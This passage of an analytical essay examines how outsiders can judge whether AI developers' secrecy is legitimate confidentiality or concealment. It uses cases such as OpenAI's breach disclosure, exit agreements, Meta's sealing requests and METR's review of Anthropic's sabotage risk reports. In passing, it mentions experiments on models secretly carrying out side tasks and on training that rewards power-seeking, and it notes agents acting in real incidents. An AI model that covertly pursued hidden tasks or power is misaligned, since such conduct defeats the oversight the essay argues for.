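Those reasons explain why OpenAI had nobody to warn, but not why the public learned of the breach from a newspaper about 15 months later. A short delay while OpenAI secured its systems would have been sensible. But the company was telling governments and customers that it could look after powerful technology, and a theft of technical details was relevant to that claim. It could have announced the breach without revealing what the hacker had learned.

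Leopold Aschenbrenner, an OpenAI researcher, warned the board in a memo that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign spies. OpenAI later dismissed him, and he said the memo was part of the reason. OpenAI denied this and disputed his description of its security. Outsiders can't easily settle this disagreement, but OpenAI did confirm the breach itself, telling the Times that it had dealt with the incident and informed its board.

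#### Exit agreements

For years, OpenAI also made it risky for former employees to speak. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox in May 2024 that departing staff had to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose company shares they had already earned, which for some were worth a very large sum.

A confidentiality agreement can protect trade secrets, but a ban on criticism also covers opinions and facts that are already public, so it protects the company's reputation far more than its technology. Such a ban also means readers can infer very little from the silence of people who left OpenAI before May 2024.

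Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had never taken back anyone's earned shares, and that he hadn't known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents with similar provisions and his signature. OpenAI said it would drop the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it, except where the company had also promised not to criticize them.

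In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission about other OpenAI agreements. They alleged that the agreements discouraged staff from going to regulators, in part by making them give up rewards for reporting. OpenAI said its policy protected employees' right to make such reports.

In its *Raising Concerns Policy* (January 2026), OpenAI lists AI safety among the subjects staff can report and tells anyone unsure whether something counts as misconduct to "tell us anyway". This is an improvement, but the policy mainly covers reports to the company itself. SB 53 now protects some safety staff who go to the authorities. Neither the policy nor the law gives employees a general right to hand confidential documents to a journalist, so former employees can criticise OpenAI more freely than they can release evidence to support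 their criticism.

An insider may have a grievance or may have seen only part of an event. Specific dates and documents are stronger evidence than a general complaint about culture, and partial confirmation from the company, as OpenAI gave for the 2023 breach, is stronger still.

### Delays that protect somebody

A company can often publish the fact of an incident while it withholds the dangerous details. The main exceptions are short.

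| Reason to wait | When the reason expires | What the company can do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers could still use the flaw | Once a fix exists and users have had time to install it | Tell the software's maker at once, and announce the incident without describing the flaw |
| The victim's systems are still exposed | Once the victim has secured them, usually within days | Tell the victim privately at once |
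| Publication would identify a victim who wants privacy | Perhaps never, for the name | Describe the kind of victim and the harm |
| The police ask for time | On a date agreed with the police | Preserve the evidence and tell anyone who needs to protect themselves |
| The company doesn't yet know what happened | Within days for a first notice, and perhaps weeks for a full report | Publish what it knows and list what it doesn't |

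OpenAI's handling of the software flaws in the Hugging Face case mostly passes these tests. It told the maker of the affected software about one flaw on 6 July, the day after finding the damage, and later worked with the company on fixes. This is the approach in OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) for flaws it finds in other people's software. OpenAI announced the attack in July and published the technical details in August. It withheld the name of one affected organisation, calling it "Organization 1", but readers lose very little because it described what the agents had done with an account there.

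OpenAI handled the wiki incident much worse. It said it treated this incident differently because it lacked a standard for such cases, but the wait made nobody safer. If Reuters is right that OpenAI's leaders knew for weeks, they could have told the wiki's owners on the first day and written the standard afterwards.

A developer can show whether it discovered an incident late or disclosed it late by giving the dates of the event and its discovery in every entry of its public log. If OpenAI found its two "critical" incidents months after they happened and published them within days, the main problem was its monitoring. If it found them quickly and then waited, it should be able to name the person or system that the delay protected.

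## Deciding whether a refusal is confidentiality or concealment

Proving that a fact is a trade secret doesn't settle whether a company is right to withhold it. Buccafusco, Masur and Varadarajan (2025), in *Trade Secrecy's Information Paradox*, imagine a music streaming service with a secret algorithm for choosing songs. The algorithm might only match songs to listeners' moods, or it might also favour songs that let the service pay musicians less. Both versions would be valuable, unknown to rivals and carefully guarded, so both could qualify as trade secrets. Somebody has to examine the algorithm to find out which version the service uses, but if the public examines it, it is no longer secret.

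Outsiders have the same problem with AI developers, but they can often see how a developer handles the material it withholds. Seven questions help them judge how it does so.

1. Has the developer named the interest it is protecting?
2. Would disclosing this particular item harm that interest?
3. Does the developer withhold only as much as it needs to?
4. Has it offered the material for confidential review?
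5. Will the secrecy end?
6. Does the developer publish the same kind of information when the news is good?
7. Has it given every audience the same account?

### Trade secrecy and public accountability

Companies have claimed many kinds of facts as trade secrets. Kapczynski (2022), in *The Public History of Trade Secrets*, mentions Google's claim over the water and energy use of a data centre in North Carolina, and Bank of America's claim over executive bonuses after a public bailout. She argues that outsiders find such claims almost impossible to disprove because they don't know what is really secret or valuable inside a business. Her solution draws on early Supreme Court cases that put the public's right to know first. She thinks legislatures should be able to make disclosure a condition of selling a product whenever the information helps people understand what the product is. On this view,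 a legislature could require a developer to describe its training data even if the developer proved the data was a trade secret.

*Machines as the New Oompa-Loompas* (Fromer, 2019) focuses more on competition. Fromer argues that cloud computing, machine learning and automation now keep companies' secrets safe from rivals, as the Oompa-Loompas did with Willy Wonka's recipes, and proposes weakening or removing some trade secret protection to restore the balance.

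Buccafusco and colleagues accept that secrecy can hide serious harm, but they defend it because a company may never pay to develop an algorithm that rivals can copy, and patents and copyright protect algorithms poorly. They are also sceptical of charging companies for secrecy in the hope that only those with valuable inventions will pay. A secret that hides wrongdoing is worth at least as much to its owner as an innocent one, so guilty companies would pay too.

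In AI, the argument that secrecy protects investment is strongest for training methods, which are expensive to develop but easier to copy. It is much weaker for the fact that an incident happened, because that fact is not the product of investment. Evaluations fall in between, since a developer that has to publish every result may decide to run fewer tests.

### Why these seven questions help

Readers have something to check when a developer names the interest that its secrecy protects. The word "proprietary" is too vague because, as Buccafusco and colleagues point out, a secret can have economic value simply because it hides embarrassing or fraudulent conduct from the public. They discuss legal scholar Camilla Hrdy's proposal to count only a secret's value in a competitive market and ignore its value to the owner's reputation. They doubt that courts could apply this rule, since the same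 figure can interest a rival and embarrass the company. Readers can still use the distinction by looking for a statement of who would do what with the information, such as "a rival could copy our filter," rather than a general claim such as "disclosure would harm our business."

The harm a developer cites also has to come from disclosing the specific item it withholds. Kapczynski describes airbag manufacturers that tried to stop regulators from releasing data on how their airbags performed, rather than how they were made. A court rejected the claim that the performance data was a trade secret. AI developers can likewise have a good reason to withhold how they trained a model but a poor reason to withhold how often the model fails a safety test.

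Courts have long experience judging whether secrecy is wider than it needs to be. JD Supra quotes a ruling in which the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, told judges to weigh sealing requests "line-by-line" and explain their decisions. The court reasoned that most litigants have no incentive to protect the public's access. The same is true of a developer editing its own report. Officials can be just as careless about how much they withhold. In an interview with Written Description (2022), a law blog, the legal scholar Christopher Morten recalled that the US Food and Drug Administration announced a shortage of a COVID drug in 2020 but said it couldn't legally name the drug.

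Refusing confidential review is one of the strongest signs of concealment. A trustworthy reviewer is very unlikely to leak secrets to rivals or attackers but may well criticise the developer, so a developer that refuses should explain why. Morten (2023), in *Publicizing Corporate Secrets*, proposes that agencies keep "gardens" of secret information, open to noncommercial users such as researchers but closed to competitors. Rebecca Wexler, whose work Buccafusco and colleagues discuss, argues similarly that companies shouldn't be able to withhold trade secrets from criminal defendants whose cases depend on them, because judges can use protective orders to stop the secrets from spreading.

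Some evidence suggests that such protections hold. According to a Department of Justice article, US authorities pursued hundreds of trade secret theft cases in almost 20 years, and none appears to have made a secret public. The department has a reason to reassure companies, because it wants them to report thefts, but a serious leak would have been hard to hide from the company that owned the secret. A developer can still have a decent reason to refuse a particular reviewer, such as the reviewer's weak security or conflict of interest, but it should then be willing to suggest someone else.

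Most commercial secrets lose their value, so it matters whether the secrecy will end. Hrdy and Lemley (2021), in *Abandoning Trade Secrets*, argue that a company can lose a trade secret without revealing it, for instance if the information becomes obsolete. An AI developer should therefore be able to say whether an old secret still has any value. Users' privacy, however, may need protection indefinitely.

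Suppose a developer reports that one model refuses 99% of dangerous requests, then calls the next model's refusal rate proprietary. Rivals could learn about as much from either number, so the most likely explanation is that the second is worse. This inference holds only if good and bad results are equally safe to publish, which may not be true of a bioweapons test.

A developer may reasonably give a regulator more detail than it gives the public, but the two accounts should agree. Confidentiality can explain why a public account leaves out figures, but not why it sounds more certain than the private one, as Anthropic's public account of the speed of its research did. If the accounts conflict outright, at least one is wrong, and their dates help to show whether the company learned something new between them or was telling each audience what it wanted to hear.

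### Five refusals compared

| Refusal | Signs of confidentiality | Signs of concealment | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's redactions in its 2025 report on sabotage risk | It named two interests and marked each small cut; METR read the full text | It gave no end date | Confidentiality |
| OpenAI's delay in publishing the technical details of the Hugging Face attack | It announced the attack first, told the maker of the affected software, and published five weeks later | It changed its description of the main model without explanation | Mostly confidentiality |
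| xAI's refusal to describe its training data in more detail | It named trade secrets, and rivals might be able to use the names of its sources | It didn't say how its data differed from competitors' | Unsettled for the names of sources, weak for most other topics |
| Meta's first request to seal court papers about pirated books | One document title may have been sensitive | A judge found that the purpose was to avoid bad publicity; Meta's next request was much narrower | Concealment |
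| OpenAI's secret funding of the FrontierMath test | The secrecy lasted only weeks after the test's announcement | It protected neither the questions nor any interest that OpenAI named, and OpenAI controlled when it ended | Probably concealment |

The verdicts apply to individual items, not to companies. OpenAI had a good reason to withhold details of software flaws in July 2026, but its silence about the agents that wrote to a German wiki would fail most of the tests.

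The Meta verdict is the firmest because a judge read the documents. No judge or similar authority has ruled on FrontierMath, and OpenAI may have had a commercial reason that it never gave. These cases don't prove that the tests work, since it is easy to devise tests that fit known outcomes. A better check would be to record verdicts on current refusals and compare them with what comes out later.

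### An illustrative calculation

Rough odds show how much two warning signs should change a reader's mind. Suppose that before looking at a particular refusal, a reader thinks the odds that it is concealment are 1 to 3, a probability of 25%. The reader then learns two things:

- **The developer hasn't named the interest it is protecting.** Suppose 60% of concealing developers do this, and 20% of those with a sound reason. This sign is three times as common among concealers, so it multiplies the odds by 3, to 1 to 1.
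- **The developer has refused confidential review.** Suppose 50% of concealers refuse, and 10% of the others. This multiplies the odds by 5, to 5 to 1.

The probability of concealment is now 5/6, or 83%. Under the same assumptions, it would be about 8% for a developer that names an interest and accepts review, because the first fact multiplies the odds by 40/80 and the second by 50/90.

All of these inputs are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. With starting odds of 1 to 9, the same two warning signs give a probability of 63%. Nobody knows the true starting odds for AI developers. A regulator's records on drug companies, described below, suggest that companies often ask for more secrecy than they need, but a company can do that without hiding anything discreditable.

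Readers also have to avoid counting one sign twice. A cautious legal department might tell a company to give no reasons and admit no reviewers, so both signs would have the same innocent cause. If, among developers that give no reasons, 60% of concealers and 40% of the others refuse review, the refusal multiplies the odds of concealment by only 1.5, raising the probability from 50% to 60%. Before multiplying, readers can ask whether the second sign would still surprise someone who already knew about the first.

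### When the reason is itself confidential

A developer may be unable to explain its silence without revealing what it is protecting. If it says it can't discuss a safeguard because attackers can still bypass it, attackers learn where to look. A reader who applied the tests strictly would condemn this developer because it couldn't publish its reason.

A neutral reviewer is the best remedy, and METR's work with Anthropic is an example. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of sabotage by the company's models was very low. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) judged the report's redactions by their scope, their justification, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements with the report. The redactions covered matters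 such as how Anthropic filtered its training data, and METR agreed that they protected commercial information or guarded against misuse.

METR also got Anthropic to reveal a little more. Some of the redacted material concerned how much more computing had gone into Claude Opus 4 than into an earlier model, which mattered to METR's view of what Opus 4 could do. METR recommended summarising that material, and the final report kept the figure secret but disclosed that Anthropic had given METR an estimate, so readers learned that an outsider had used it.

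Confidential review can hurt a developer's case as well as help it. After Anthropic privately shared more evidence for METR's March 2026 review of another Anthropic report, METR downgraded a concern about whether training rewarded power-seeking. But Anthropic also told METR about flaws in an experiment on whether the model could secretly carry out a side task. METR published this and became slightly more suspicious of the report's other experiments.

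But reviewers can miss things. METR wrote in the same review that Anthropic had privately told it facts that weren't in the report, and that METR hadn't assessed whether leaving them out was appropriate. Buccafusco and colleagues argue that public disclosure exists partly because independent scientists and journalists catch what official reviewers miss. They cite an estimate that tens of thousands of people died because scientists couldn't see safety data on the drug Vioxx. Reviewers may also have too little time. The US Federal Trade Commission, for example, has ten people to handle more than 1,500 public-records requests a year.

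#### Redaction logs

A log of redactions helps when a developer can describe what it removed. For each cut, the log would give the kind of information removed, the reason, who outside the company has seen the information and when the developer will reconsider the cut. METR's Sato published an informal log of this kind when he listed the cuts from the GPT-5 evaluation. California's SB 53 requires developers to describe and justify their redactions in the documents it covers, which is part of what the log would contain.

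The best evidence that itemised reasons work comes from medicine, where a regulator also checks them. The European Medicines Agency (EMA)'s *Clinical data publication* says that drug companies have to justify each commercial redaction in the trial reports the agency publishes. In the first year, from October 2016, EMA accepted only 24% of the proposed commercial redactions. Quigley's *EMA Clinical Data Publication (CDP)* reports that the accepted ones affected 134 of about 1.3 million pages. EMA rejected the others for reasons such as the information already being public or containing nothing innovative.

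AI developers would probably deserve a higher acceptance rate. Patents protect a drug after the company publishes its trial data, whereas secrecy may be the only protection for a training method. Checking every redaction is a lot of work. EFPIA, the European drug industry's association, suggested that the agency review redactions only when somebody asks for the document. That would save time but leave unjustified redactions in place until somebody noticed them.

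### Rewarding companies that keep no records

A developer that runs a test and redacts the result looks more secretive than one that never ran the test. If readers penalise only redactions, they give companies a reason to know less or write less down. Citeline's *Protecting CCI And Partnership Submissions For EMA's Clinical Data Publication Policy* reports a senior official at the drug company Janssen as saying that the safest way to keep confidential information out of a published trial report is to leave it out when writing the report. That can be sensible if the information is irrelevant to the trial, but it means that low redaction counts can be misleading.

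A redaction log covers only results that exist, so it can't reveal tests that were never run. It would help if developers published a list of planned tests before running them, and later marked each as published, withheld or not run. Not running a test should count against a developer if it had promised the test or if the danger was obvious. The safety frameworks that SB 53 requires are a partial version of such a list, and the Midas Project's complaint about OpenAI shows that outsiders can use a framework to spot a possible omission. There is little evidence yet that such lists make developers run more tests or keep better records.

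### Punishing candid companies

Developers that disclose their failures give critics material that silent competitors don't. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that filters meant to stop its models from helping build biological weapons had been off for some of its contractors' conversations for eleven months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) called this more serious than the findings most coverage had led with. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, instead gave the company credit for volunteering alarming facts, assuming it hadn't left out worse ones.

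A reader can reasonably credit a developer for reporting a lapse promptly without excusing the lapse itself. One way to do this is to keep two records for each developer, one of what went wrong and another of how quickly and fully the company disclosed it. The length of the delay matters more in the second record than the number of incidents, since a developer with good monitoring will find more of them.

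A company deserves more credit for candour when it could easily have kept quiet, and less when a journalist or a subpoena was about to reveal the same facts. If one developer reports a gap in its filters, it also helps to ask its competitors whether theirs ran without interruption over the same period, and to record any that don't answer.

It isn't clear whether such credit would persuade AI developers to report more, now that California has used OpenAI's own publications against it in a lawsuit. They would have a much stronger reason to report if a regulator publicly reduced a penalty because of a prompt report than if commentators praised them.

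### When the verdict is uncertain

Many refusals will not be clearly confidentiality or concealment, and "unsettled" is a good verdict for them. The verdict is more useful if the reader also writes down what evidence would change it. The developer could often provide that evidence without revealing the secret, for instance by saying whether anyone outside the company has seen the withheld figure.

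People may have to act before they know whether a refusal is concealment, and how sure they need to be depends on the harm each mistake would do. If a hospital choosing an AI system thinks that wrongly trusting the developer would be four times as harmful as wrongly distrusting it, the hospital should take precautions once the probability of concealment exceeds 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. A journalist who thinks that a false accusation is nine times as bad as missing a true story should wait until the probability exceeds 90%. If the probability is 83%, the hospital should demand a warranty or buy from someone else, while the journalist should keep reporting and describe the refusal without accusing the company of a cover-up. A regulator with the power to see the material can ask for it instead.

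An outsider can sometimes answer the underlying question without learning the secret. Buccafusco and colleagues describe "black box" testing, in which an expert feeds chosen cases into an algorithm and studies the results without seeing how it works. For example, a researcher can test whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice to some groups of patients, even if the developer won't publish its own results. But the test can't show what the developer knew or when.

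Insiders can help distinguish confidentiality from concealment. *Tailoring a Public Policy Exception to Trade Secret Protection* (2017) explains that nondisclosure agreements can silence the people best placed to reveal illegal activity. However, US law now protects employees who disclose a trade secret to the government in confidence to report a suspected violation. An outsider who suspects that a developer broke the law can therefore direct a source to the authorities or a lawyer, which is safer for the source than leaking the documents.

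An unsettled verdict also needs a review date, because the evidence may improve. For example, if xAI's case against California ends and the company still hasn't identified any data source that its competitors lack, readers will have good reason to think it has none worth protecting.
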